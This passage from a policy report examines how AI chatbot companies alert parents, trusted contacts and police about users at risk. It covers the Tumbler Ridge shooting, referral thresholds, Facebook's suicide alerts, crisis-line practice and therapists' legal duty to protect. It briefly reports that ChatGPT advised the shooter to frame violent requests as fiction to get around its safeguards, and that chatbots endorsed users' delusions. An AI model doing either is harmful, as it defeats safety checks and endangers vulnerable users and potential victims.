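The Youth AI Safety Institute has ties to the industry. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that makers of some products the institute evaluates help to fund it, and Consumer Reports notes that Common Sense Media helped advise OpenAI on its parental controls. Neither tie gives the institute an obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's failures. The institute also found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure from a user. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so they can more easily afford the staff.

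### Alerts at other companies

Other large developers have been slower to introduce alerts about what a user writes to a chatbot. In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm, and said it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI. In 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing parents how long their child spent on the app and which characters they talked to. It omits what was said in the chats, so a parent might notice a jump in hours but would not learn of a suicidal message. The company later barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

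Google's Family Link lets parents turn off Gemini for younger children and notifies them when a child first uses it, but neither feature is a crisis alert. None of these three companies seems to offer adults anything like Trusted Contact.

### Whether contact from another person helps

OpenAI bases Trusted Contact on evidence that social connection protects people against suicide. Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, endorses this reasoning in OpenAI's announcement. But people with close relationships may differ from isolated people in many other ways, and an automatic message to a relative is different from a close relationship. No one seems to have run a trial of alerts from a chatbot.

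The closest long-running research is on "caring contacts", short friendly messages that clinicians send to patients after a crisis. In a trial published in 2001, the psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom studied 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts and had turned down or dropped out of further treatment. Over five years, researchers sent half of them 24 brief letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing in return. Fewer people in that group died by suicide. The difference was statistically significant in the first two years and narrowed after that.

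Later trials have had less clear results. Allison Milner and colleagues combined studies of letters, postcards, phone calls and crisis cards in a 2015 review. People who received these contacts harmed themselves about a third fewer times on average. The share who harmed themselves at all was only slightly lower, and neither that difference nor the one in suicide deaths was statistically significant. Suicide is rare enough, even among recent patients, that most trials are too small to detect a moderate effect on deaths.

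Caring contacts also work differently from an alert. The patient gets several scheduled messages from a service they know, without having to say anything alarming first. An alert goes to someone else, once, and its effect depends on how that person responds, since a calm visit could help a lot but an angry phone call could make things worse.

A closer comparison is a trial by the psychologist Cheryl King and colleagues with 448 teenagers hospitalized for suicide risk. Half received the usual treatment, and the other half also named adults to support them. Staff taught these adults about the teenager's condition and treatment, and phoned them regularly for three months. The first results showed only limited benefits. But when the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, 2 teenagers in the supported group had died, compared with 13 in the other group. These deaths were from all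 causes, and the numbers are small, so the true effect could be much weaker than it looks.

The adults in King's trial had training and regular contact with professionals. OpenAI's contacts get an explanation when they accept the invitation and a link to guidance when they receive an alert. A frightened relative is unlikely to read that guidance carefully before calling. OpenAI could offer contacts a short course when they accept, and ask them then which local services they would phone. It could test the course by offering it to a random half of new contacts and later asking users whose contacts were alerted whether the contact's response helped.

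### Decline that triggers no alert

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. Parents can also get alerts about eating disorders and violence. None of OpenAI's published categories covers mania, delusions, emotional reliance or dementia, and no other large developer seems to offer such an alert.

In one exchange from the institute's test, a tester using a 13-year-old's account linked to a parent's described not sleeping for three days, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all and tell no one. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A real parent would probably have wanted to know at least about the lack of sleep.

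This kind of alert could have helped Jim, whose family did not suspect the chatbot. A message telling his partner Megan only that his conversations with Grok had become worrying might have prevented months of confusion.

Such alerts would also be riskier than those for self-harm. Clinicians often disagree about whether a passage shows a delusion, so reviewers would make more mistakes. If a user believes that their family is plotting against them, a warning that ChatGPT may contact their sister could seem like proof. If a user has dementia, the person who receives the alert may be someone who wants control of the user's money.

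When decline is gradual, a company at least has time to ask the user before alerting anyone. Some people with bipolar disorder already agree with a relative on early signs of mania, such as several nights with little sleep, and on what the relative should do about them. A chatbot company could let users make a similar plan, choosing the signs and the contact while they are well. The company would still need to show that its system can recognise those signs in ordinary chats. Few people who have never been manic or psychotic would think to sign up, and Jim, who had no history of either, probably would not have.

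## Reports to police and emergency services

A company can't alert a trusted contact if the user never named one, and a trusted contact is usually the wrong person to handle a threat against someone else. A company that sees an acute risk can still call the police or an ambulance. This is its most intrusive response. The user has no say in who comes, and the company can't undo the visit if it made a mistake.

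### Different rules for suicide and violence

In August 2025, OpenAI described different rules for threats to others and for self-harm. If its systems detected a user planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversations and could ban the account. The team could also tell the police if it saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

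For adults, OpenAI still seems to treat risk to others differently from risk of self-harm. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company promises to notify the police only about an imminent and credible risk to others. For people at risk of self-harm, it offers crisis resources, notices to parents and the trusted contact. Teenagers are a partial exception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI does not seem to have published how often it has done so.

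The police can also approach OpenAI. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose data when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, which would include a suicidal user. A family that found a note could call the police, who could ask OpenAI to help find the person. Such requests are rare. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. According to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, OpenAI received ten in the previous six months and disclosed data in only one case.

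Other companies have explained less. Anthropic reported at least two Claude users to the police in 2026. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or at what threshold. Under its rules for Facebook and Instagram, Meta works with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm, and Google's privacy policy lets it share information to protect users or the public. Neither company seems to have published a threshold for reporting conversations with its chatbot.

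### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automatic system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some recommended doing so, as The Next Web (2026) reports, but the company's leaders decided against it and OpenAI banned the account. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

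Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for finding returning banned users failed to detect. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people and injured 27 in an attack that began at a family home and ended at the town's secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police released her name.

News outlets, including Bloomberg in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), first reported the ban ten days after the attack. Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February and came away disappointed. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said Canadians expected companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

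Two days later the ministers received a letter from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) promised a direct line to the Canadian police, further work on its referral criteria, better detection of banned users who return, and crisis resources suited to the user's area. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", and that under the new ones it would have referred the account it banned in June.

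If OpenAI changed its criteria before the attack, it could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, including this one. Rereading the cases that had already divided its staff would have taken little work. Reporters asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria, but it had not answered by the time Global News published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. In March, Solomon asked Altman to apply the new rules retroactively, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. Any company that lowers its threshold should apply the new one to past cases without being asked.

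In an April letter to Tumbler Ridge, quoted by DW, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack more than seven months later. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believes it could have. The police might have visited the house, spoken to the family and asked about guns. They might also have read some violent scenarios with no plan in them and closed the file. The ban on its own did very little. Only Van Rootselaar learned from it that OpenAI had noticed her, and she remained free to start again on an account with no history.

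It is also hard to say how clear the warning was. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The magazine did not describe its sources. Outsiders may eventually be able to judge the warning, because OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

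### The changed test

Before the change, OpenAI's reviewers looked for credible and imminent plans for violence. Now they can refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed a target, a means or a time, as long as the conversations suggest that violence may be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Suppose a user writes for three weeks about being humiliated at work, mentions buying a gun, and then asks who would look after his dog if he went away. He has named no victim and no date. Reviewers would probably have banned him or left him alone under the old test, but under the new one they could call the police. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers can now infer it from a pattern, so signals across conversations matter much more than before.

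Research on school shootings gives some support to this approach. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 attacks at American schools. In about four-fifths of them, someone knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning the attack, but fewer than one attacker in five had directly threatened the target. A company that waited for an explicit threat could miss many attackers. The study covered only people who went on to attack, so it can't show how many angry teenagers say similar things and never hurt anyone.

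The new test relies on judgement, so reviewers will disagree more often about whether three weeks of messages add up to imminent danger than they would about whether a message names a victim. OpenAI has not published its detailed criteria, so outsiders can't check O'Leary's statement that the June account would now qualify.

### What has happened since

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 15 a week. Even if ChatGPT still had only the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier, that would be roughly one referral a week for every 50 million users. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not give figures for earlier quarters or say how many cases led to an arrest. It has promised a safety report every six months from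 early 2027, without committing to particular statistics. The most useful statistic would be the share of referrals that the police found to be serious. OpenAI would need the police to tell it what they found, and could ask them to with each referral.

One referral concerned a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida whose girlfriend had left him in March 2026. In his messages to ChatGPT, he first described the break-up and later threatened to rape and kill her, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) ("Florida man described a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported it"). OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May. By then he was threatening her family too. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his abusive messages to her, and then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges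 in August and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* ("US man who told ChatGPT of murder plan arrested after OpenAI report").

This is close to the strongest case for police referral. The user's messages got worse over weeks, the woman at risk was identifiable, and the police could compare what he told ChatGPT with what he had sent her. She knew he was harassing her, but apparently not how far his plans had gone.

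The Brazilian case that OpenAI cited as a success is less clear. According to Rijo, Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that the man is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

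The Florida officers also received only the user's side of the conversation. This is a serious gap, because the chatbot's previous reply can make a threat look very different. The chatbot may have set up a role-play or encouraged a delusion. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbots endorsed delusions more often than the users did. A company that refers a user to the police should include enough of the chatbot's replies for officers to understand the exchange.

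Anthropic's two known reports are harder to assess. On a Friday in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and nobody had arrested him by early September. Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home. According to Brinsa, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

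Either explanation could be true, or it could be an excuse. The police had good reason to check both users, since each had named a target and claimed to have a gun. Whether a message that nobody else was meant to read should count as a crime is a separate question, and a company that reports a user can't control what prosecutors do with the report.

### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook has much longer experience of sending help to people who may be suicidal. In 2017 it began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. The software also looked at comments, since a friend's comment such as "Are you OK?" is often a good sign that something is wrong. Trained staff reviewed the most worrying cases and could ask local emergency services to make a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. That November, Facebook extended the programme to most of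 the world, except the European Union.

Facebook reported that its software had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. Some of them were in danger, and a quick visit may well have saved lives. But Facebook did not publish how many were not suicidal, how many went to hospital against their will, or how they were doing a month later. In 2019, researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous argued that the programme resembled medical research and should meet similar standards of consent and openness.

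In December 2018, The New York Times described one mistaken, or at least disputed, case. Facebook had called the police in Ohio about a woman who seemed to have posted that she would kill herself when she got home. She told the officer that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he insisted that she go to hospital.

A similar programme at a chatbot company could be far larger. If OpenAI requested welfare checks for only 1% of the roughly 1.2 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would make about 12,000 requests a week, or more than 600,000 a year. Chatbot users have also had less warning that someone else might read what they write. People who post on Facebook know that their friends will see their posts, while many people confide in ChatGPT because nobody they know will see what they say.

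### How crisis lines decide

Crisis lines use the term "active rescue" for sending emergency services to someone who has not agreed to it. The American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline allows this as a last resort, after the counsellor has tried to work out a safer plan with the caller. The service says fewer than 2% of its contacts lead to an emergency dispatch, and some of those callers agree to it.

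In a 2016 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined reports on 491 calls to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now the 988 Lifeline) in which counsellors had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The counsellors secured the caller's cooperation in about three-quarters of the calls and sent emergency services without it in about a quarter. So even when the risk was imminent, counsellors could usually avoid a forced rescue by talking with the caller. The study relied on the counsellors' own accounts and did not track whether the callers survived.

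Other services have different policies. Samaritans, in Britain, gives more weight to a caller's right to decide, but makes exceptions, such as for someone no longer capable of deciding. Trans Lifeline, an American service run by and for transgender people, never calls emergency services without consent. It argues that many of its callers have good reason to fear the police.

A chatbot company's reviewers are in a weaker position than any of these counsellors because they only read, and can't ask the user whether she is alone or would let a friend come over. It would be better to offer her a live conversation with a trained counsellor before anyone calls the police, which would give her a chance to explain a false alarm. This would not work if she refused to talk or wrote that an attempt was already under way. An ambulance is clearly justified when an attempt is under way, so a strict rule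 against referring any self-harm case seems wrong.

### What police and hospitals can do to someone who is ill

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, came to believe in April 2025 that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he had met through ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that his father called the police during a crisis, then called again to warn them that his son was mentally ill and to ask them to bring non-lethal weapons. Taylor ran at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him. The officers may have had only seconds to react, but his father had given them a clearer warning than a chatbot company usually could.

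Most police contacts with people in crisis end without injury, and only a small fraction end in death. But from 2015 to 2024, the Washington Post counted roughly 1,000 fatal police shootings a year in the United States, and in about a fifth of them the person killed had a known mental illness. The danger is probably much lower in countries where most officers are unarmed. In some American cities, mental health workers respond to calls about people in crisis instead of police, but a company in California can't easily arrange this for a user whose town it may not know.

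A police visit can also lead to hospital. In 2025, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy published a study of how involuntary hospitalisation affects people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Patients whom doctors hospitalised were more ill to begin with than those they sent home, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the fact that some doctors hospitalise more readily than others, and that chance largely determines which doctor a person sees.

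Suppose a strict doctor hospitalises 80 of every 100 people and a lenient one hospitalises 60. If chance decides which doctor each person sees, the two groups should be equally ill on average. Any difference in their later outcomes should then come from the extra 20 hospitalisations in borderline cases, where one doctor would hospitalise the person and the other would not.

In borderline cases, hospitalisation roughly doubled both the risk of dying by suicide or overdose and the risk of being charged with a violent crime in the three months after the evaluation. There were signs that people lost earnings and housing, which may partly explain the increases.

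The method works only if strict and lenient doctors do not differ in other ways that affect patients, such as how well they arrange follow-up care. It also cannot measure the effect of hospitalisation in the most severe cases, because almost every doctor would hospitalise those people. They may benefit a great deal. The study covered one county, whose hospitals may be worse than others. Everyone in the study had already reached an evaluation, so the study did not measure the effect of a police visit alone.

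Even so, the result matters for any company considering a lower threshold for reporting suicide risk. The clearest cases would already qualify under a high threshold, so a lower one would mostly add people about whom reviewers are unsure. Many of these people would probably be borderline for a doctor too. Reporting them could lead to involuntary hospitalisation, as about one in seven school alerts did in Polk County.

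### Wrong addresses, delays and false reports

A company can send help only if it knows where the user is. It may have an email address, a billing address and a rough location from the internet connection. The user may have moved since entering the billing address, and the connection may show only the city, or the wrong country if the user hides their location. Officers who go to an old address lose time and may frighten whoever lives there now.

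Reporting is harder when the user is in another country. OpenAI reached the Brazilian police through the FBI and a ministry, and Canada's ministers had to ask the company for a direct contact. OpenAI can't maintain a good contact in every town where people use ChatGPT. In some countries attempting suicide is still a crime, so a report meant to save someone could lead to their prosecution. If a user in a dictatorship threatens an official, the police may pose more danger to the user than the user poses to the official.

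A report about imminent danger can come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's spokesperson described the company's August report as "our safeguards process working as intended", although more than three days had passed since the threat. If the man had been serious, he would have had the whole weekend and Monday to act. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a target for how quickly it contacts the police. OpenAI's one-hour target for Trusted Contact would be a reasonable starting point.

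A reviewer who takes every murder scene seriously will report novelists to the police, but one who dismisses anything labelled as fiction will miss people like Van Rootselaar, if she did present her violent requests as stories. Reviewers need to look for details that a story doesn't require, such as the name of the user's own school.

Hoaxes may become a bigger problem as people learn that chatbot companies call the police. Somebody could open an account in a former partner's name and type threats into it to get the police sent to the partner's home. People already use hoax telephone calls this way. In 2017, a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch, an innocent man, after one such call sent officers to his house. A company could reduce the risk by telling the police that it has not verified who wrote the messages. It should also be wary of a new account that contains only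 a threat and a full name and address.

### Whether to lower the threshold

Eby wants every AI company in Canada to follow the same minimum threshold for reporting. He argues that the companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for getting it wrong. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that he had already called in February for "a consistent standard across the country". His argument is strong because OpenAI's leaders overruled some of the employees who had read the messages, and no outsider reviewed that decision until eight people were dead. A shared standard would also keep a careful company from losing users to one that promises never to report anyone.

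A common standard doesn't have to set a low bar for reporting, however. If companies face penalties for missing a killer but none for reporting a harmless person, they will report almost anyone to the police. Officers can look into each case at 15 referrals a week worldwide, but at several thousand they would start to skim, and could miss the next serious case even if OpenAI had reported it.

Those who oppose more police involvement also worry that it will silence people who need to talk. Research on therapy provides some evidence for this. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber surveyed clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and reported in 2020 that about 70% had done so because they feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation. The sample was small, and people may not behave the same way with chatbots as with therapists. But a user who fears a visit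 from the police can switch to another chatbot in a minute, perhaps one that runs on their own computer, where no company can monitor it.

Fear of being reported to police may also stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, which most of them never act on. Someone frightened by an urge to hurt his brother may be safer if he can describe it and get a sensible reply. If he stops writing about it, the company also loses its chance to notice that he is getting worse. Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's referrals have discouraged users from disclosing such thoughts.

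On balance, the case for a lower reporting threshold is much stronger for threats to others than for suicide. A person under threat has not agreed to the risk and usually doesn't know about it, and the police can warn them or look for a weapon. When only the user is in danger, the company can often try a counsellor or a trusted contact first. The Allegheny County study also suggests that forcing help on someone in a doubtful case can make things worse.

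## The therapist's duty to protect, and whether it reaches AI companies

No American court seems to have held that an AI company must warn anyone about a dangerous user. Lawyers who think courts should create such a duty usually start with therapists, who have had one in California since the 1970s.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help in getting Poddar committed. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff to take no further steps to detain Poddar. Poddar killed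 Tarasoff that October. Nobody had warned her or her parents, who sued the university, the therapists and the police.

Under American tort law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers. A stranger who overheard Poddar in a bar could legally have said nothing. The main exception is a special relationship, which makes one party legally responsible for protecting the other, or for protecting outsiders from the other. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court found such a relationship between therapist and patient, and concluded that therapists must warn people whom their patients endanger. The court also reasoned that the failed attempt to detain Poddar might have driven him out of therapy and made him more dangerous, and that people who add to a danger must warn of it. On that theory, the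 parents could also sue the police, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion.

*Psychotherapists' Duty to Warn* recounts that psychiatrists criticized the decision and that the court agreed to rehear the case, apparently in response. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) replaced the earlier opinion, dropped the claims against the police and turned the duty to warn into a duty to protect. A therapist who decides that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should have decided so by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or calling the police. The court decided only that the parents could sue. The parties later settled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*, so no jury considered whether Moore's call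 to the police was enough.

The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. It also put public safety ahead of confidentiality, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

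Two judges wrote separate opinions that are relevant to chatbots. Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because Moore had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they *should* have predicted, since he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting violence. William Clark dissented, arguing that a duty to warn would lead to more violence overall. He thought that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that a warning would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. He also thought that therapists afraid of being sued would warn about or lock up many harmless people, since many patients make threats but few carry them out.

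### Whether the duty made people safer

The economist Griffin Edwards tested something close to Clark's prediction in a 2014 article in the Journal of Law and Economics. States adopted duties to warn at different times, and some required warnings while others only allowed them. Edwards compared how homicide rates changed in states that adopted a mandatory duty with how they changed elsewhere over the same years, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%.

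The estimate depends on the assumption that homicide would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups of states. That is doubtful for the 1980s and 1990s, when crack cocaine and gang violence hit some states much harder and earlier than others. A state might also have adopted the duty because of a shocking local killing, when violence was already rising. Newer statistical research has shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effects change over time.

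The size of the effect is also surprising. In a state with 400 homicides a year, a 5% rise would mean 20 more. If people with severe mental illness committed about a tenth of the 400, the homicides they commit would have to rise by half, from 40 to 60, to account for the whole increase. Therapists also see many patients who are not severely ill, so the extra homicides could come from a larger group, but the effect would still be big for a rule that most patients have probably never heard of.

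Edwards's study is therefore weak evidence that a duty to warn increases violence, but a good reason not to assume that such a duty reduces it. The study also can't simply be applied to chatbots. A patient who avoids therapy loses treatment, but a user who avoids ChatGPT may lose very little, or may even be better off if the chatbot was reinforcing a delusion.

### The limits of the duty

The California Supreme Court narrowed the duty four years after its second Tarasoff decision, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A boy in county custody had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, but not which one. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within 24 hours he killed a boy who lived a few doors away. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat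 did not point to a "readily identifiable" victim.

The court thought that general warnings would be so common that people would ignore them. It also quoted a calculation much like the one in the section on accuracy. If one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test correctly classifies 95% of killers and 95% of non-killers, then testing 100,000 people will flag 95 killers and 4,995 harmless people. Fewer than 2% of those flagged would be killers. Mathew Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinions, dissented. He pointed out that the calculation came from an argument about locking people up, and that a warning to the boy's mother would have been a small burden and might have led her to watch him.

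California's legislature narrowed therapists' duty in 1985. Under Civil Code section 43.92, a therapist is liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Taking these steps protects a therapist from a lawsuit, but AI companies have no similar list to follow. An amendment that took effect in 2013 removed the word "warn" from the description of the duty, leaving only "protect".

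A therapist's duty to protect can also arise when a family member reports the patient's threat. In Ewing v. Goldstein (2004), a father told his son's therapist that the son had threatened to kill an ex-girlfriend's new partner, and the son later did so. As GoodTherapy's *Tarasoff v. Regents* explains, an appeal court treated a threat passed on by an immediate family member the same as one reported by the patient. By analogy, a message from a user's mother to a chatbot company's support desk could matter as much as anything in the chat logs. The analogy is imperfect because a therapist often knows the family, while a support desk can't easily tell a worried mother from a vindictive former partner.

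Other states vary widely. In Volk v. DeMeerleer (2016), Washington's supreme court went much further than California, holding that a psychiatrist must take reasonable precautions to protect anyone the patient might foreseeably endanger, named or not. The patient, Jan DeMeerleer, had sometimes described suicidal and homicidal thoughts during years of treatment, but he never named his former fiancée or her children as targets. In 2010 he killed her and one of her sons, and then himself. Texas's supreme court declined in 1999 to require warnings at all, so therapists there may report a threat to medical staff or the police but don't have to. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 that permit disclosure and 4 with no such rule. If courts extended these rules to AI companies, a company with users in every state could face very different duties for the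 same message.

### When the person in danger is the patient

All of these cases concern danger to other people. Most of the users in this report were mainly a danger to themselves, so Tarasoff is much less useful to their families.

The leading California case is the Court of Appeal's *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978). Tammy Bellah was seeing a psychiatrist in Berkeley while her parents spent the academic year in New Jersey. The psychiatrist recorded in his notes that she was disposed to suicide, but did not tell her parents. After she died, they argued that *Tarasoff* required him to. The court disagreed because it read *Tarasoff* as allowing a therapist to break confidence only to prevent violence to others, and it worried that a duty to report suicidal patients would make treatment harder.

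The psychiatrist still had a duty to Tammy herself. A therapist who knows that a patient may attempt suicide must take reasonable steps to prevent it, and an expert would normally have to say which steps were reasonable. Griffin (2011), a lawyer for a Californian therapists' association, gives examples such as more frequent sessions, a hospital admission or bringing a relative into the treatment plan. California law allows therapists to tell relatives or the police in an emergency. Sharing information can even be required when a patient moves to a new doctor. CAMFT's *Don't Fumble The Information* describes a case in which a jury found a psychiatrist negligent for not telling a patient's new doctor about her past suicide attempt and current risk. He had argued that he owed no such duty because she endangered only herself.

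People who give advice without a licence have faced even less legal risk. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, attended a large church in Los Angeles and discussed his problems with its pastors. In 1979, while he was in hospital after a suicide attempt, he told two of them separately that he was sorry he had survived. They did not pass this on, apparently assuming that the staff already knew how ill he was. He died by suicide weeks later. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It explained that knowing someone is in danger does not by itself create a special relationship.

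A chatbot company would probably cite the Nally decision in its defence. Like the pastors, it is told intimate things, has no clinical licence and can't control where the user goes. But the court also wanted to protect free and religious counselling, and noted that the legislature was encouraging voluntary, noncommercial help, whereas OpenAI sells subscriptions. Doctors had also examined Nally several times after his suicide attempt, and the pastors had encouraged him to cooperate with them, so the pastors' silence probably made little difference. Silence could matter more when a user has told only ChatGPT.

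Schools and universities can owe more. In Eisel v. Board of Education (1991), friends of a 13-year-old girl in Maryland told a school counsellor that she planned to kill herself. Two counsellors questioned her, she denied it, and they did not tell her father. She died soon afterwards. Maryland's highest court held that once counsellors know of a pupil's suicidal intent, they must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. The court emphasised that a phone call would have been only a small burden.

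Massachusetts extended a narrower duty to universities in Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2018). A university must take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has stated plans or intentions to die by suicide, or has attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling. These steps could include starting its own prevention procedure, arranging care or, if the student refuses help, notifying an emergency contact. Non-clinical staff do not have to infer from vaguer signs that a student is suicidal. MIT won because Han Nguyen had never told its staff of a plan and his earlier attempts dated from well before he arrived.

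These two cases are probably a better starting point for self-harm than Tarasoff, because they base the duty on what the institution actually knew and don't require a counsellor to forecast a death. An explicit plan typed into ChatGPT would meet the Nguyen test if courts treated the company like a university and treated receipt of the message as knowledge, but months of growing hopelessness without a stated plan would not. Such a rule would cover many cases of acute risk but almost none of gradual decline.

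### How far the comparison with therapists holds

A court would first have to find a special relationship between the company and the user. In 2018, in another case against the University of California, the state's supreme court listed features that such relationships tend to share. One party depends on the other for protection, the other has more control over that protection, the relationship covers a limited group of people, and the party with the duty often benefits from the relationship. A lonely user who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day arguably depends on it, and OpenAI benefits from the use. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, who are not a limited group. A court could solve this by recognising the relationship only with users who have confided a serious risk, but that would come close to creating a duty from knowledge alone, which the state's supreme court rejected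 in Nally.

A company's duty might also depend on how people use its chatbot. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), wondered whether a therapist's obligation might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, cites survey data suggesting that Americans may get more mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other single provider. It adds that some chatbots have claimed to hold a therapist's licence or promised confidentiality they could not provide. Such claims would make it harder for a company to argue that it should not be treated like a therapist.

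The comparison is weakest on professional skill. Courts judge therapists by what a competent colleague would have done, and decades of training and practice help define that standard. Nobody has established what a competent reviewer at an AI company would do with a flagged chat, so Mosk's complaint about therapists applies more strongly to AI companies. A jury might use the company's own written policy as a guide, but that could punish a company for writing a stricter policy than its competitors.

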